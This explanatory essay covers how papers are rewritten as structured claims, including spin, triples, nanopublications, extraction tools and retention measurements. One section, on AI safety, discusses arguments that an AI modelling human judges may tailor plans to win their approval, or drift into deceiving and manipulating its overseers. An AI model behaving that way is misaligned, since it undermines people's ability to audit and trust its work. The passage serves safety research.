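# Rewriting scientific papers as neutral structured claims: what is removed, what remains and what is lost

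## Why would anyone want findings without the authors' prose?

A scientific paper reports findings and argues for them. Its authors choose which results to put first, how firmly to state them and which adjectives to attach, with editors, reviewers and funders in mind. Several projects now try to separate the findings from the argument. Some turn each finding into a structured claim, a record with fixed fields such as subject, relation, object, conditions, effect size and source. The smallest such record is a triple, which has only a subject, a relation and an object. A knowledge graph is a database that links many entities through labelled relations of this kind. Other projects restate the results in new prose without the persuasive wording (neutral rewriting), or leave the text alone and flag the suspect phrases. A filter is any step of this sort, whether a person or a program carries it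 out.

### The layers of one sentence

The sentence below comes from no real paper, and the drug does not exist.

> This groundbreaking trial shows that velsomine restores healthy sleep in adults (self-rated sleep quality +0.6 points against placebo, p = 0.03) and may reduce dependence on sedatives.

Suppose the trial followed 120 patients from a single sleep clinic for four weeks, and the quality scale runs from 0 to 10. Suppose also that, before the trial began, the investigators had registered a different main outcome, total sleep time measured by a wrist monitor, and that the drug did no better than placebo on that outcome.

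Patients on velsomine rated their sleep slightly better than patients on placebo did, by 0.6 points. If the drug had no effect, about 3 trials in 100 would show a difference at least that large.

The prose also affects how strong a claim sounds. "Shows" and "restores healthy sleep in adults" are overstatements, claims worded more strongly or more broadly than the paper's own evidence supports. The evidence here is a slight shift on a questionnaire at one clinic. "May" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks uncertainty or limits. But hedges do not always signal modesty, and in this case the trial never measured sedative use, so "may" lets the authors raise the idea without having to defend it.

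"Groundbreaking" is a value word, and here it is hype. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) defines hype as hyperbolic or subjective language that authors use to glamorize, promote, embellish or exaggerate their research. It starts from an older rule of thumb that an adjective is potentially hype if it carries a positive judgement and can be removed or replaced without losing any meaning. Without "groundbreaking", the sentence reports the same trial. The rule depends on context, since "meticulous" is a boast when it describes a literature search but a plain instruction when it describes how to stop bleeding in surgery. The paper also distinguishes hype from inflated certainty, such as writing "causes" instead of "might cause". A filter has to treat the two differently, because deleting a hype adjective leaves the claim intact, while correcting an inflated verb requires checking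 the evidence.

The remaining layer is the decision to report this result at all. No particular words in the sentence express that decision, and the sentence doesn't mention sleep time. Selective reporting means choosing which studies, outcomes or analyses to report based on how they came out. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, distinguish between reporting a disappointing outcome in the results section but not in the abstract and never mentioning an outcome listed in the protocol. If the velsomine authors also presented sleep quality as the main outcome all along, that would be outcome switching. Leaving disappointing outcomes out of the abstract is common in some fields. In one sample of wound-care trials that Chiu and her co-authors describe, 32 of 43 reports included at least one statistically nonsignificant outcome in the main text, but only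 12 of the 43 abstracts did.

Careful rewording cannremove every misleading impression a paper gives. For example, "Patients on velsomine rated their sleep 0.6 points higher than patients on placebo" is accurate but still leaves a reader thinking that the trial succeeded.

Spin is the umbrella term for reporting that makes results look more favourable than the evidence warrants. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, add that spin may be unintentional. They think it is almost impossible to tell from a paper whether its authors meant to mislead, misunderstood their statistics or copied common practice. Researchers define spin differently. Of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, 20 defined it as reporting that distorts interpretation in a favourable direction, 9 as a mismatch between results and conclusions, 3 as unsupported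 causal language and 3 as overinterpretation or unwarranted extrapolation. Boutron and Ravaud's definition covers the remark about sedatives because it includes claims that go beyond the data. The statistical advisers of a dental journal, in *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* (2025), call such claims extrapolation and use "spin" only for distortion within the study itself. Two tools described as removing spin may therefore remove different things.

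### Why authors write persuasively

Authors put a positive spin on their findings mostly because it helps them get published, or appears to. Boutron and Ravaud describe an experiment in which peer reviewers received one of two versions of a manuscript that differed only in whether the main finding was positive. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. They also found more errors in the methods of the negative version, although the methods sections were identical. Authors who have met this response several times will look for a positive way to present their results, and some reviewers even ask for spin.

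Promotional language is also associated with more funding and more citations. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. One extra promotional word per hundred was associated with about 46 per cent higher odds of winning the grant, after controls for the applicant's record and the proposal's style. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) counted words from nearly the same list in more than 130,000 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. A rise of one percentage point in the share of promotional words, roughly two words in an average abstract, predicted 9 to 14 per cent more citations a year. Credit also goes to whoever reports a finding first,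 so researchers describe their work as "the first study showing" a result.

These are correlations, and researchers may simply use stronger language when their work is stronger. Peng and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since proposals with more promotional language also scored higher on innovativeness, measured by how unusual their combination of cited work was. But the innovativeness score did not itself predict funding, so reviewers may have responded more to the wording than to the innovativeness it partly reflects.

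Persuasion isn't dishonest in itself. Someone has to choose which of forty analyses goes in the abstract, and writers who believe a result matters are entitled to say why. Batalo and colleagues argue that "revolutionary" was a fair description of penicillin, since infections such as pneumonia had no effective treatment before it. Boutron and Ravaud consider spin a detrimental research practice, but they also report the opposing view that rhetoric is "an essential element of science communication". A filter removes honest advocacy along with the rest, so building one is justified only if there is a use for which that advocacy gets in the way.

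### Searching and combining

One use for such findings is reading at scale. Nobody can keep up with all of neuroscience, as Parkinson (2026) points out in *Writing science that humans and machines can read*, and researchers now use language models for much of their searching and summarising. Papers are poorly suited to this because they are narratives with selective emphasis, their abstracts lean towards headline results, and "control" may mean different things in two studies of the same topic. Parkinson leads MetaBeeAI, a project that uses language models to extract structured information from papers, beginning with work on how pesticides affect bees. The models summarised key findings well, but they confused species that a paper had tested with species that it only mentioned for comparison, and they often failed to match findings to the right methods in papers with several experiments.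 Such mistakes carry over into any analysis that uses the extracted information.

Parkinson's remedy is to publish a machine-readable summary beside each paper. A language model drafts it and the authors correct it, so that it records what they studied, how they tested it and the core numbers. She wants to keep the prose for human readers and use the summaries to compare papers. Fifty sleep trials can fit into one table if their summaries list dose, duration, number of patients and change in score under the same headings, which isn't possible with their discussion sections. Persuasive wording such as "groundbreaking" drops out as a by-product, because the summary has no field for it. Each claim does need a record of the paper, passage, authors, date and method of extraction behind it, so that a doubtful reader can check the source.

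### Copyright

Another reason is that paywalls and licences keep many researchers from papers they need. *Project Alexandria* (Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to convert those papers into structured records that anyone may share. The plan relies on an old distinction in copyright law, which protects the way an author expresses a fact but not the fact itself. In the United States, section 102(b) of Title 17 excludes from protection "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". German law protects a text only if it reaches a threshold of originality, the *Schöpfungshöhe*, and does not protect bare facts or scientific discoveries.

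A machine must copy a paper to read it, and somebody must then publish what it extracted. Both acts need a legal basis. Schuhmann and colleagues justify the copying in Germany under sections 44b and 60d of the Copyright Act, which permit temporary copies for text and data mining, and they accept a duty to delete the originals afterwards. In the United States they rely on fair use, which depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Courts applied it in favour of the digital library HathiTrust and Google's book-scanning project. They argue that the extracted records can be published because copyright does not protect facts, provided that the records reproduce neither the wording nor the distinctive arrangement of the source.

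This analysis comes from the project itself and was written to advocate it. The American rulings it cites concern search and computational analysis of scanned books, which are fairly different from publishing an article's findings in another form. The market test seems to be the weak point. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that their records do not replace the article as something to read, but they also report that the records keep about 95 per cent of its facts, and many people open a paper only for the facts. One could reply that a publisher has no claim to sales of something it never owned. The condition about arrangement could also be a problem, because a database that works through a paper paragraph by paragraph, as this one does, may keep much of the order of the paper's argument.

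A filter designed to remove copyrighted wording won't necessarily remove spin. The triple "velsomine, restores, healthy sleep" copies no protected expression, but it overstates the finding as much as the original does.

### A scientific AI that knows little about people

The AI safety motive concerns the systems that learn from papers more than the people who read them. A language model trained on human writing learns about the world, but also about what the writers want, what they believe and what persuades them. Some safety researchers would like an AI that is very good at natural science but lacks much of this knowledge about the writers.

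An early version of this idea appears in *Behaviorist genie*, an undated entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It describes an AI that understands material objects and technology but may model minds only in a few approved, simple ways, like a behaviourist psychologist who refuses to discuss inner life. The hope was that such a system could still achieve something very important but would find it much harder to deceive or manipulate its programmers.

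Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, made the fullest case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They ask the reader to imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a city. Its plans look sensible and come with arguments, metrics and supporting evidence. If the AI models transit well and people poorly, a plan that looks good to human judges probably is good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If the AI also has a detailed model of what human judges approve of, it may have fitted the plan to their approval, which is then weaker evidence that the plan is good. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information the AI's outputs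 share with the human judgement used to audit them, the less independent the audit is. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers and gets a mark that reflects skill at exams.

They also worry that a modest bug or design error could turn a system with accurate models of people into one that manipulates them, because such a system is "very close to human manipulation in design space".

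Kumar and Garrabrant's example of safer training data is a computer-generated virtual environment, as opposed to human text and video. They do not discuss rewriting scientific papers, but their argument easily extends to it. Published papers are a large record of what got past reviewers, so a model trained on them can learn both what is true of sleep drugs and what makes a paper about sleep drugs convincing. A scientist checking the model's next proposal would have trouble telling which kind of learning it reflected. Training on structured claims might teach the model what is true of the drugs and much less about how to make a paper convincing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists choosing training data to shape a model's abilities among the powerful methods for controlling what models can do and tend to do, but warns that experiments of this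 kind are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

There are serious objections, several of which Kumar and Garrabrant raise themselves. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer, and a trial of a sleep drug reveals at least that people want to sleep. It is also unclear how to tell a system what to do in a complicated world if it doesn't know what people want. Human oversight is another problem, because a system will tend to learn about the people who constantly inspect and correct its reasoning. In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He added that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble anyway.

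In the more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing less. They want their Scientist AI to predict what people will do, including when they deceive, without picking up human drives by imitation, so they would record most human writing as things that somebody asserted. The velsomine authors' enthusiasm could then stay in the data, labelled as theirs, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant's argument would be a reason to leave it out.

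Different filters therefore have conflicting requirements. Parkinson's summaries should keep the hedges, because a reader who combines trials needs to know how sure each team was. A copyright filter could leave "groundbreaking" in place, because copyright doesn't protect a single adjective. A filter for an AI meant to know little about people might have to go further than either and account for which trials the authors chose to publish. Each kind of filter raises the same three questions: what it removes, how much of the authors' intention persists in the choice and pattern of the remaining claims, and what scientific ability a human or machine reader loses along with the prose.

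## What does a neutral structured claim look like?

What a filter removes from a paper depends largely on the format used to record the finding. Some formats can hold only a single relation between two things, while others can hold a dozen measurements and the conditions under which they were made. A real trial illustrates the difference better than velsomine, because the sentence reporting the trial's main result contains no adjective anyone would call hype.

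### A trial with no clear winner

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a trial, published by Osborne and colleagues in 2002, that compared two drugs for postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that had worsened on earlier hormone treatment. The abstract comes from a collection that other researchers assembled to study spin, and they replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". The trial followed 400 patients for a median of 16.8 months. Its main outcome was time to progression, or how long a patient went before her cancer got worse. According to the abstract, treatment A "was as effective as comparator B", with a hazard ratio of 0.92, a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14 and P = .43.

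The hazard ratio compares how fast cancers progress in the two groups, counting at each moment only the patients whose cancer has not yet progressed. A ratio of 0.92 means that the rate was 8 per cent lower on treatment A. The 400 patients are only a sample, so the true ratio may differ. The confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, here from a rate 26 per cent lower on treatment A to one 14 per cent higher. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. The P value is far above velsomine's 0.03, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

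So the trial did not establish which drug is better. Saying that one is "as effective as" the other is a stronger claim. To show that two treatments are equivalent, investigators choose in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. If doctors would accept progression up to 10 per cent faster on the new drug, the trial has not ruled out an unacceptable loss, because the interval reaches 14 per cent. With a margin of 20 per cent, the same interval would show that the new drug is not unacceptably worse, though it might still be considerably better. The abstract gives no margin. If failing to find a difference were enough to show equivalence, a trial of 40 patients could show it more easily than a trial of 400, because the smaller trial would be less able to detect a difference.

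### Triples

The technical standard for triples is *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. The Resource Description Framework (RDF) is W3C's format for knowledge graphs. RDF calls the relation in a triple the predicate. The object may be a number or text, but the predicate always links exactly two things. Anyone who asserts a triple claims that the relation holds, and a graph is the claim that all its asserted triples are true.

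The obvious triple for the trial is:

(treatment A, as effective as, comparator B)

The triple has no value words, so a program that looks for hype would flag nothing, but it keeps all of the spin. In one respect it is worse than the abstract, which gives the interval in brackets right after the claim, so an attentive reader can object. The triple omits the interval, the patients and the outcome. Changing the relation doesn't help much. When researchers rewrote this abstract without spin, they used "was not more effective than". As a bare triple, that overstates the evidence against a benefit, because the interval is compatible with a 26 per cent advantage.

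Triples remove some persuasion, such as the emphasis gained by opening with the best result and repeating it in the conclusion. An RDF graph is a set of triples, so a repeated triple counts once, and W3C treats the order of triples in a file as irrelevant to their meaning.

RDF can also hold the numbers, though only by a detour. W3C notes that relations among more than two things need an indirect expression. The usual solution is to create an extra item that stands for the comparison itself and attach everything else to it:

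- (comparison 1, treatment, treatment A)
- (comparison 1, comparator, comparator B)
- (comparison 1, outcome, time to progression)
- (comparison 1, hazard ratio, 0.92)
- (comparison 1, lower confidence limit, 0.74)
- (comparison 1, upper confidence limit, 1.14)

Many richer records work like this, including the Knowledge Units that Project Alexandria extracts from papers. But RDF doesn't require it, and people who make triples by hand often stay close to the authors' phrasing. *Sentence, Phrase, and Triple Annotations to Build a Knowledge Graph* (2020) includes triples from the results of a paper on question answering. One records that a dataset "got" the "best MAP" (mean average precision, a score for ranked search results), and the next adds that this was the best "among all previous work". Another records "comparable performance", and further triples keep the paper's justification for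 not doing better, which is that the system used no extra annotated resources or special training strategies. None of these triples contains a score. One has lost its real subject, so it now means that a dataset called Wiki QA is "more effective than other models".

### Nanopublications

A nanopublication combines a small set of triples with a record of where they came from. Barend Mons and Jan Velterop proposed the idea around 2009 so that researchers could cite a single finding rather than a whole article. According to Dublin Core's *Nanopublication*, the assertion holds the finding, the provenance records how somebody arrived at it, and the publication information gives the nanopublication's own creator, date and licence.

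The wrapper can hold a lot of detail. Kuhn and Krauthammer (2012), in *Underspecified Scientific Claims in Nanopublications*, distinguish data, which researchers observe directly, from claims, which generalise from data. A careful curator could publish the hazard ratio and its interval as data, and publish "as effective as" separately as a claim. According to the documentation for nanopub, a software library for writing these records, provenance can also include the kind of study and its parameters. But a nanopublication is still valid if it contains only the spun triple, the name of the person who entered it and a date, and its formal completeness may make the claim look better supported than it is.

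One way to limit the damage is to restrict which relations people may use. Knowledge Pixels' *Expressing a simple causal, spatio-temporal, or comparative relation* is a nanopublication from 2023 that serves as a form for making others. The form suggests subjects and objects from Wikidata, a public database of concepts, and offers 28 relations, such as "causes", "prevents" and "has larger value than". Nobody can enter "transforms the treatment of". Nobody can enter "as effective as" either, and the nearest option is "has similar value as":

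(time to progression on treatment A, has similar value as, time to progression on comparator B)

This sounds more technical but has the same fault. The form has no field for a number, so a reader can't tell how similar the values were. "Has different value from" would be equally unsupported. The list has no relation for an inconclusive trial, so the safest choice is the vague "compares to", which leaves the result unstated.

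Provenance may be minimal in practice. In the form's own record, it is a single line that attributes the assertion to one person's researcher identifier. That is enough for a form, but a clinical claim would also need the study design and the numbers.

### Sentences from a template

Formal relations are difficult to write, so some projects use controlled English. Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications*, proposed sentences that are atomic (one thought each), independent (clear without the surrounding text), declarative (complete, and capable of being true or false) and absolute. They call them AIDA sentences. "Absolute" means that the sentence leaves out how certain the claim is and how anyone discovered it, so "probably" and "evaluation showed that" both go. The trial becomes:

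> Treatment A is as effective as comparator B in postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that has progressed on endocrine treatment.

This meets all four conditions but overstates the finding more than the abstract did. The abstract uses "was", which a reader can take as a report about 400 patients. AIDA sentences are typically in the present tense, which presents the finding as a general truth. Kuhn and colleagues knew that dropping uncertainty would look suspicious, and they wanted to store it separately, in the provenance. They sketched a form with three tick boxes, for a hypothesis, a probable truth and an established fact, but had no concrete proposal yet for how to model uncertainty. Tick boxes would also record the authors' confidence, which is part of the problem in a spun abstract.

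Bucur, Ceolin, Kuhn and colleagues (2021), in *Expressing High-Level Scientific Claims with Formal Semantics*, went back to formal logic with a template they call the super-pattern. It has slots for a context, a subject, a qualifier, a relation and an object, and only the context is optional. The qualifiers have fixed numerical meanings: "generally" stands for at least 90 per cent of cases, "mostly" for at least 50, "frequently" for at least 10 and "sometimes" for at least 0.1. For these qualifiers the completed template has the logical form

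P( ∃z (o(z) ∧ i(z, x) ∧ r(y, z)) | s(y) ∧ c(x) ∧ i(y, x) ) ≥ q

The formula covers every thing *y* of the subject type *s* that is in the context of some *x* of the context type *c*. It requires at least a fraction *q* of these things to have relation *r* to some *z* of the object type *o* that is in the context of the same *x*. The symbol *i* means "is in the context of". Adding "can" to a qualifier weakens the claim so that the relation only has to be possible, which suits a treatment that works but that few patients have received.

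For the trial, a curator might write that, in the context of all women with this kind of cancer, time to progression on treatment A "generally" has a similar value to time to progression on comparator B. "Generally" here means for at least 90 per cent of the women. Nobody observed that share, because the trial compared two separate groups and didn't measure the same woman's time to progression on both drugs. Other renderings are possible, but each needs a qualifier that a hazard ratio doesn't supply, so the precise format forces the curator to add a claim that wasn't even in the spun abstract.

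Bucur and colleagues' worked example has a similar problem, although the specialists who did the rewriting had no stake in the result. The source abstract reports that in a cross-sectional study of Korean women, obesity was most closely associated with knee osteoarthritis when a metabolic abnormality accompanied it. In the AIDA version, obesity with metabolic abnormality "is closely associated with" knee osteoarthritis. In the super-pattern, the combination "frequently" co-occurs with knee osteoarthritis in the context of all persons, although the context slot could have specified Korean women. The abstract's comparison of obesity with and without the abnormality has been replaced by a statement about how often two conditions occur together.

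The template could still express 68 of 75 claims from randomly chosen papers, and the remaining seven were simple enough for an ordinary triple. But filling it in takes judgement. When four of the paper's authors independently formalised 25 claims and then reviewed one another's anonymised versions, all four agreed on a best version for only 2 claims. Discussion raised that to 21 and cut the share of versions that at least one of them considered mistaken from 38 to 6 per cent, though the paper acknowledges that social influence may explain some of the agreement. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) later put the super-pattern into a fill-in form for nanopublications, with a field for the qualifier.

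### Tables and database rows

The Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG) is an online platform where researchers describe findings in a form that computers can search. Its comparisons look like ordinary tables. *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science* (D'Souza, Auer and colleagues, 2026) explains that each column is a contribution, such as one device or experimental set-up from a paper, and each row is a property. The platform stores numbers as numeric values with units, takes categories from a controlled set of values, and links each column to its paper. Underneath, the table is still a graph of triples, connected through an extra item.

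In that layout, two outcomes of the breast cancer trial might look like this:

| Property | Time to progression | Duration of response |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the trial | main outcome | secondary outcome |
| Patients | 400 | 400 |
| Measure, A against B | hazard ratio (below 1 favours A) | ratio of average durations (above 1 favours A) |
| Estimate | 0.92 | 1.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.74 to 1.14 | 1.10 to 1.67 |
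| P value | .43 | below .01 |
| Median on A | 5.4 months | 19.0 months (responders only) |
| Median on B | 3.4 months | 10.8 months (responders only) |

The time-to-progression column has no place for "as effective as" and doesn't need one. A reader who understands hazard ratios can see that the trial is compatible with both a useful benefit and a modest harm. Someone combining it with other trials can use these figures in the calculation, but could not estimate an effect from even a thousand triples of the form "as effective as".

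The other entries help prevent misreadings. Without the row for the outcome's role, the favourable result on duration of response would look as important as the main result. Without the notes on direction, a program might treat 0.92 and 1.35 as opposite findings, though both lean towards treatment A. The medians need the most care. If cancers had progressed at a steady rate in each group, a hazard ratio of 0.92 would put the medians about 9 per cent apart, or roughly 3.7 months against 3.4, but the reported medians are 59 per cent apart. A median depends only on when half the patients had progressed, while the hazard ratio draws on the whole follow-up, so the groups probably differed more around that point than elsewhere. A table with only the medians would be accurate, but it would show treatment A two months ahead and omit the much smaller difference suggested by the hazard ratio.

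Large databases of this kind already exist. *AskChem* (Yan, Martiniani and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry database with 2.4 million claims from 147,000 papers. A record has fields such as reactants, conditions and measurements, and a confidence score for the extraction. Every claim also has a type, an identifier for the source paper and a verbatim quotation. The quotation lets users check the record, though Yan and colleagues note that this establishes where a claim came from without proving that it was interpreted correctly. The quotation also brings back the authors' wording. A record of the breast cancer trial in this style could have the interval in one field and "was as effective as comparator B" in the next, and a language model would read both.

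### Who chooses the fields

The ORKG can hold "best MAP among all previous work" as easily as a voltage with its unit, so the choice of platform does little to make a claim neutral. The fields a record must contain matter more. On the ORKG, the creator of a template chooses them. ORKG's *Template Course* has the creator specify the fields that users fill out and the values each one accepts. ORKG's *Template Visualization Diagram* explains the notation, in which 0..1 makes a field optional and 1..1 makes it mandatory. If the confidence interval is 0..1, a curator can enter the hazard ratio alone, or leave out both and write "as effective as" in a field for the result. If it is 1..1, the record is incomplete until somebody finds the interval. Templates are themselves optional, since ORKG leaves users relatively free in how they model their data. *ExtracTable* (2025), a tool developed around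 the platform, has researchers define the fields themselves before a language model fills them in.

Designers of formats therefore decide what counts as content, much as authors decide what goes into an abstract. They can leave out important things without intending to persuade anyone. One table that D'Souza and colleagues converted compares light-emitting devices on seven properties, including efficiency, threshold voltage and lifetime. It has no field for measurement error or the number of devices tested, so a figure from one unusually good device would look the same as an average over fifty. The conversion kept the selection of properties from the original review.

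Extra fields can also do harm. A template for clinical trials could require the interval but also require a "conclusion" field with the options "better", "same" and "worse". Osborne's trial fits none of these, but whoever fills in the form will probably pick "same".

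## How do machines turn papers into claims, and how much survives?

A specialist needs 30 to 90 minutes to extract the relevant data from one article on materials for fusion reactors, according to *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026). At an hour a paper, the 147,000 papers in AskChem's chemistry database would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. Large databases therefore rely on software, usually a chain of programs that each process the previous one's output. An early mistake carries through to the final output, where it is formatted just like the correct data.

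### From file to text

Most papers circulate as PDFs. *Ontology-aligned structuring and reuse of multimodal materials data and workflows* (2026) explains that a PDF records where each character sits on the page but not which characters form a word, a paragraph or a table row. A parser has to rebuild these groupings from the layout, and it may read straight across two columns, misplace a caption or split up a table.

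*Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta, 2026) compared several parsers on 4,521 open-access articles, using the publishers' tagged text as the standard. All of the parsers had word error rates of roughly 10 to 14 per cent on bioinformatics articles. On materials science articles, which are full of formulas and units, the rates ranged from 6 per cent for dots.ocr to 37 per cent for Docling. Many of these errors are harmless, such as a missing space before a unit.

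Tables are a bigger concern because they hold the numbers that a neutral record needs. GROBID, the parser behind several of the largest open collections of papers, scored only 0.16 out of 1 at locating tables in one test set. Foppiano and colleagues raised the score to 0.94 by adding a program that first marks the tables on an image of the page, but Docling still read the cells more accurately. Omissions are hard to notice afterwards. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a parser reads a clean page of company ratings and leaves out one category's label and its 25 per cent weight, while keeping the neighbouring labels and all three scores. A similar omission in parsing the breast cancer trial could leave the favourable ratio of 1.35 without the label that marks it as a secondary outcome.

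The next program cuts the text into pieces for a language model to process. A single sentence may lack the name of the drug or the group of patients, but a long passage mentions many things, which makes the model more likely to attach a value to the wrong one. Sbodio and colleagues found in preliminary tests that paragraphs generally worked better than sentences. But a paper often describes its patients in one section and reports their results in another, so a model that processes one paragraph at a time can't always connect the two.

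### Which sentences count as claims

Researchers don't agree on how many claims a paper contains. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier collection in which annotators marked about 205 claims per paper. Its own rule counts only contestable statements about a named task, dataset, method or similar item, and yields about 32 per paper. The prompt in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which extracts claims from astronomy papers, allows at most five. The papers come from different fields, but the different rules probably explain most of the gap.

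A limit of five forces the model to choose, and the astronomy prompt tells it to prefer conclusions, then interpretations, challenges to earlier methods, decisive quantities and finally secondary measurements. In the breast cancer trial, that order would put "as effective as" above the hazard ratio. Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Inspector*, tell their model to leave out background, motivation and bare performance figures. This suits their goal of tracking what a research field works on from year to year. If the same instruction were used to filter out persuasion, it would remove some of the authors' advocacy, but also the numbers that a reader needs to check the rest.

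Models apply a rule fairly well once people have agreed on it. Verma and colleagues gave three language models 294 sentences from papers on sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions in text. Human annotators had found claims in 113 of them. A majority vote of the models reached an F1 of 0.864. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that contain claims, with recall, the share of real claims found. Only 2 claims were missed by all three models. Relying on a single model is riskier, since one of them, Qwen3.6, found 76 per cent of the claims in results and later sections but only 42 per cent of those in abstracts and conclusions. A database built with it would underrepresent the papers' main findings, which might accidentally reduce the emphasis on them.

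Three members of Karimov's team rated 136 claims that their system had extracted from abstracts. They judged between 90.5 and 97.8 per cent of them good, meaning that the claim made one point, stood on its own, described a contribution of the paper and was faithful to the abstract. The most common faults were details that the abstract didn't support and background presented as the paper's own contribution, which credits the paper with somebody else's finding. Karimov and colleagues also note that the wording of claims changes from run to run, so two databases built from the same papers with the same prompt may state a finding differently.

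### Filling the fields

Finding a claim is easier than breaking it into parts. For each claim sentence, Verma and colleagues asked the models for a subject, an object and one of 13 relations, such as "outperforms", "is comparable to" or "other". The best model scored 0.79 for subjects, 0.60 for relations and 0.55 for objects. If these scores were accuracies and the errors were independent, the model would get all three parts right for only about a quarter of the claims. Errors tend to cluster in difficult sentences, so the true share is probably higher.

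The human annotators also disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.80 on whether a sentence contained a claim but only 0.46 on which relation it expressed. In one sentence, a kind of grammatical information "complements well with" another way of representing a text. One annotator labelled the relation "other", another "is suited for" and the third "is comparable to". Some of the models' errors must therefore be on sentences with no agreed answer. This is a serious problem for a filter because overstatement is usually in the relation.

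When a claim that "our model" beats its rivals is taken out of its paper, readers can't tell which model it refers to. Verma and colleagues first have a language model write a short profile of the paper, including the name of the proposed method. A simple rule then replaces "we" and "our model" with that name. If the profile contains the wrong name, or the paper proposes two methods, the rule can repeat the mistake in every claim it changes.

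Names also vary between papers, so one article might call a drug velsomine while another uses the manufacturer's code. Sbodio and colleagues compare each name with a dictionary of known ones, reuse the existing identifier if the spelling is close and create a new one if it isn't. Matching that is too strict leaves one substance under two entries, so a search finds only part of the evidence, while matching that is too loose puts two substances under one entry and mixes up their results. Yan and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error in AskChem's subject categories.

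### Provenance and checking

AskChem's extractor returns each claim together with its quotation from the paper. PaperTrail, a research tool that compares AI-written answers with the papers behind them, extracts the claim first and then searches for the evidence (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026). It converts claims and sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then keeps the sentences whose numbers are close enough to the claim's. Closeness mainly shows that two sentences share a topic, so "treatment A slowed progression" and "treatment A did not slow progression" could easily be close together. Martin-Boyle and colleagues know this, and use the method only as a first filter before a language model makes the final selection.

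A test for Project Alexandria, the plan to free findings from copyright, shows this weakness. Schuhmann and colleagues scrambled the word order of abstracts and measured their similarity to the originals. The scrambled versions scored 0.89 out of 1, higher than the project's extracted records, which scored 0.82.

Automatic checks catch some invented content. Sbodio and colleagues flag any value that doesn't appear in the source passage and delete relations that their schema doesn't define. This doesn't catch a real number recorded in the wrong place. If a model wrongly recorded 1.35 as the hazard ratio for time to progression, the value would pass because 1.35 appears in the abstract. AskChem's checks confirm that each record has its required fields and plausible number ranges. Yan and colleagues also report a precision of 97.9 per cent for links between claims, such as "supports" and "contradicts",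 but the accuracy of the claims themselves remains unmeasured. The precision figure comes from one of the paper's authors, an expert in the field, who checked 148 links and found 143 of the 146 decidable ones correct.

Readers can check a claim against its source if they take the time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written drafts, once with ordinary source citations and once with PaperTrail, an interface that shows which claims in an answer match the papers and which relevant claims the answer omits. On a seven-point scale, the researchers' average trust in the AI was 4.22 with citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail, but they changed the drafts no more with PaperTrail than with citations. The sessions were short and PaperTrail was harder to use, so people with more time might behave differently.

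### How much of the content survives

Project Alexandria offers the most direct measurement of how much survives. Its program divides a paper into paragraphs of roughly 200 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words). A language model turns each paragraph into a Knowledge Unit, which lists the things mentioned, their attributes and the relationships between them. The prompt includes a few worked examples and an instruction not to copy the original wording. For longer documents, it also includes the previous ten units to keep names consistent. Each unit also contains a short summary of the context and numerical fingerprints of the source sentences.

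To find out what the units preserve, Schuhmann and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write multiple-choice questions from the original texts. It wrote three questions per abstract for 1,000 abstracts from each of four fields, and ten per paper for 200 full papers in medicine and physics. Other language models then answered the questions with no text, with the Knowledge Units, or with the original text.

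The scores with no text matter because a model can often guess correctly or may already know the answer. The useful figure is the share of the improvement from reading the original that a model still gets from the units:

share kept = (score with units − score with no text) / (score with original − score with no text)

For Gemini 1.5 Flash on medical abstracts this is (93.37 − 42.28) / (97.17 − 42.28), or about 93 per cent. On full medical papers it is (81.76 − 46.96) / (94.13 − 46.96), or about 74 per cent.

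| Text | Answering model | No text | Knowledge Units | Original | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.28 | 93.37 | 97.17 | 93% |
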